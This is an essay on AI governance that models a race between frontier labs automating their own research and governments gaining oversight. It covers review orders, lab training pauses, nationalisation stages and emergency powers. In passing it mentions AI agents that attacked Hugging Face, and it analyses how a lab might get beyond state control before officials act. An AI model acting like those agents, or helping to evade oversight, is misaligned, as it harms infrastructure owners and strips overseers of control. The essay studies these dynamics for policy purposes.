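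Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Going public would bring them closer to the kind of company Bostrom describes. That same month, the American government cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models overnight. A foreign government choosing between buying shares in an American lab and building its own AI would have to consider what its shares would be worth after another such order.

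## Is speed what decides the matter?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits have to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. Any comparison of speeds makes much the same assumptions, each of which may be wrong: that the state starts outside the lab, wants to stop it, and can't do much about how fast either side moves.

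### Would the state already be inside?

The case for soft nationalisation, which policy researchers set out in 2024, is that officials can control what matters most to them without owning a lab. They care mostly about cyber operations, weapons and what China can get hold of. Seizing a company would mean fighting shareholders and courts and, in the case of Google or Meta, taking apart a much larger business. It would be easier to put monitors in a lab, vet its customers, ration its computing power, demand security clearances for its staff or buy some of its shares. Officials would add another of these controls after each scare and take over the whole company only as a last resort.

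If that is right, there may never be a race between labs and governments. By the time a lab's AI could do its own research, officials would already be working inside the lab and have a say in how it used its models. Critics replied that a government alarmed enough by superintelligence would nationalise labs outright despite the obstacles, but that would be no better for a lab that hoped to build superintelligence on its own.

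The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a continuum from access rules to custody. It predicts that the United States will move through three stages before any formal takeover. Events since the start of 2025 only partly fit this account.

| Stage | Events that fit | Events that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: reports, tests and disclosure | CAISI tests models before release, and three states have passed reporting laws. | President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025. |
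| Conditional permission: a say over who gets a model | Commerce cut off Anthropic's models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. | The June review order rules out licensing, and Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days. |
| Operational integration: the state relies on the labs and directs some of their work | Anthropic put Claude into classified systems, and Trump signed a directive on military AI in June 2026. | The Pentagon spent months replacing Claude. |
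| Custody | Officials discussed buying shares in the labs, and a draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization". | The labs remain in private hands, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. |

In 2025 the US government mostly reduced its oversight of AI. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Some members of Congress then tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules.

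Government control over AI labs grew quickly in 2026, but not in the expected order. Washington gained a say over which models labs release before it could see what they do with the models they keep. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that labs comply with official requests that aren't backed by law, partly because they fear what officials would do if they refused. He also points out that an agency with four weeks to examine a new model doesn't need to ban it, because it can delay the release by testing slowly. The threat of delay gives the agency leverage only over a company that wants to release a model.

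The Cairo Review partly allows for this gap. It lists four triggers for tighter control: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, military dependence on the labs, a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough, and a jump in capability that officials learn about too late. The last trigger assumes that the state is not already inside the lab, so a race between lab and government is possible even on this account.

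Proponents of soft nationalisation expected government involvement to build up over two to five years. Counting from 2024, that would put officials inside the labs between 2026 and 2029. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The state is therefore also in an earlier race, to build up control before the labs automate their research, and it could lose that race too.

### A government that could act but doesn't

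On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models, but he dropped it hours before the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called him, Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. They argued that the order's 90-day review window would slow American labs in their competition with China. Musk and Zuckerberg each run a company that builds frontier models. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

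The government had already noticed the problem, drafted the text and set a date when a few phone calls changed the president's mind, so slow institutions were not to blame. A lab with good friends in the White House might not need to move faster than the government to secure its lead.

Leicht thinks the lobbying achieved little, only a marginal delay and a shorter review. He would be right in an ordinary year, but in a fast takeoff a lab would make about three and a half months' worth of progress during the 12-day delay. The lab's allies could also lobby again.

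Officials may also hesitate because they depend on the lab. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so a shutdown would also hurt a great many investors. Officials may disagree among themselves, too. The Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic while the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Or officials may want the lab to win. A president who saw it as the country's best hope against China might guard its data centres and speed up its power supply. Whether the result was still a private exit would depend on who gave the orders afterwards.

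Doubt about whether the government will act changes the odds more than most changes in speed do. In the race model, a lab with a fast takeoff and a short conversion has a 20% chance of finishing before a typical state acts. If there is an even chance that the government never acts, that chance rises to 60%. For a lab that needs six years, with a twelve-month takeoff and a long conversion, the same assumption raises the chance from 2% to 51%. The slower lab gains more, so speed matters little if politicians can be relied on to do nothing.

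A friendly government would have to keep doing nothing for as long as the lab needed. Six years contain three congressional elections and at least one presidential election. Policy can also change without an election. Ten days after Trump signed the weakened order, his administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Leicht attributes such reversals to cabinet officials who become alarmed about a particular danger. He says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. A lab with a long conversion would have to survive every such scare, while a fast one might have to survive only one or two. Speed still matters to a lab with a friendly government, because the friendliness will last for a limited and unpredictable time.

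### Can the labs slow down?

So far the lab's speed has been treated as a fact about technology, but its executives can also choose to go slower.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to pace AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group with the same faults might do. He thought that if labs spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan called for embedded evaluators, then an agreement on the pace of progress among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

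The evaluators have made the most progress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with them. Agreement among the companies is harder, partly because they may need a government waiver from antitrust law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, but this falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

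Both leading labs have also paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a fast takeoff, a lab would make more than six months' worth of progress in those 22 days, before the public could have known that the pause was over.

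Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of building it, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. The company is also trying out a rule of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The new model can still do safety and security work during those 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

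Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). By Epoch AI's count, the median leading model stays in front for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose most of a typical lead if its competitors carry on. One lab's pause may therefore do more to change who is ahead than to slow the best AI available. OpenAI complained of the same problem on 30 November, saying that its own pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

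There are good reasons to doubt how much Anthropic has slowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, as a business risk, and it kept releasing models throughout the autumn. The post concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay and the speedup could both be real, since a lab can postpone one training run while AI speeds up the rest of its research, and Anthropic admits that smaller projects are continuing.

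Anthropic and OpenAI both say they aren't trying to win alone. Amodei writes that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic wants rivals to copy its safety practices. OpenAI says it opposes a race with a single winner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set its example, and that this pushes others to race too. A lab's stated intentions are weak evidence either way, because a company planning to secure its lead before governments act would say the same things.

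On 30 November the two companies also published different ideas about who should set the pace. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but names no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the agreement. Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block a dangerous model's training and internal use, which no existing federal power clearly allows. The law would also make labs wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

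Such a wait could decide a close race. Suppose a four-month takeoff passes through two models that trigger the rule. The waits would add four to six months, so the takeoff would last eight to ten. A typical state, which needs four months to respond, would then act well before the end instead of on the last day. The 14-day version would add only four weeks. Either rule would need someone inside the lab to check that the new model was idle, or at least being used for safety work. A lab that wanted to escape government control would wait only if the law required it, so its speed would depend on how soon Congress passed the law.

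### Can governments get ready in advance?

A state can also raise its own speed before it needs to. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, recommends that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how strictly. They start from five assumptions:

- AI that transforms society may well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments act sensibly.
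- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- Because it has military uses, it will need some regulation eventually.
- Capable institutions take a long time to build.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. If governments could hire experts and write rules in a few weeks, they might as well wait. Winter and Bullock believe that governments can't, and that by the time the risks are unmistakable it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They also reject strict rules now, because badly designed ones could hold back useful AI or drive it to countries with less oversight.

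Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would shorten a particular step of the government's response. Reporting duties, tests before release and protected channels for whistleblowers would help officials notice a takeoff. If an agency could update legal definitions, officials wouldn't have to wait for Congress when a new kind of system fell outside the old wording. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and companies almost nothing.

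The obvious worry is that officials will use emergency powers when there is no emergency. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article making this case, mostly about state governors. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" disaster that threatens life or property, and they let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or commandeer property. Legislators had floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. During the pandemic, Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck down the law. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. In both states the limits came after governors had used the powers.

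The bank closures of 1933, Trump's tariffs and the June order against Anthropic all relied on laws that Congress had written mainly for other purposes. A president could likewise use a power to shut down AI labs against a company whose model had embarrassed the government.

The Cato article would keep emergency powers but restrict them. It proposes requiring a verifiable trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved, and having the declaration lapse after perhaps 14 days unless the legislature approves it. It would also limit which tools a governor may use. It argues that officials could still respond in the first hours of a real crisis.

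These limits suit a sudden disaster, such as an attack on the power grid, better than a quiet takeoff, which might give an independent body nothing to investigate. The 14-day limit is also tight, since only two of the seven emergency laws compared earlier passed within 14 days of the event that prompted them. But approving a declaration is easier than writing a law, and a longer limit, such as 30 days, would keep most of the protection.

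Failing to prepare powers in advance is also dangerous. Leicht argues that when Congress acts late, in reaction to a crisis, it often hands the executive more power, citing the Patriot Act. Legislators who write a shutdown power before a crisis can include court review, deadlines and reporting duties that they might leave out in a panic.

Governments could also gain much of the speed without the most dangerous powers. Better information could save up to three of the four months that a typical state needs to respond. Officials could misuse that information to favour a friendly company or harass a hostile one, but knowing what a lab has built does not in itself let them close it. The case for reporting duties and inside access is therefore stronger than that for a ready-made power to shut labs down.

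### When speed still decides

Speed decides the outcome if a lab will not stop voluntarily, the government would stop it once it understood what was happening, and officials can see only what the lab shows them. If evaluators inside the lab report to officials, most of the state's delay disappears and even a fast lab will probably lose. If the government does not want to intervene, a slow lab can win. If the lab's leaders are willing to halt when asked, the outcome depends on whether anyone outside can check that they have.

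In late 2026 officials still cannot see inside the labs unless the labs let them. That could change before AI automates a lab's research, but not long before. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, 14 months before OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher. The atomic energy law took more than 14 months after Hiroshima to come into effect, even though the president wanted it. This time Congress would need either the signature of a president who dropped a 90-day review after a few phone calls, or enough votes to override his veto.
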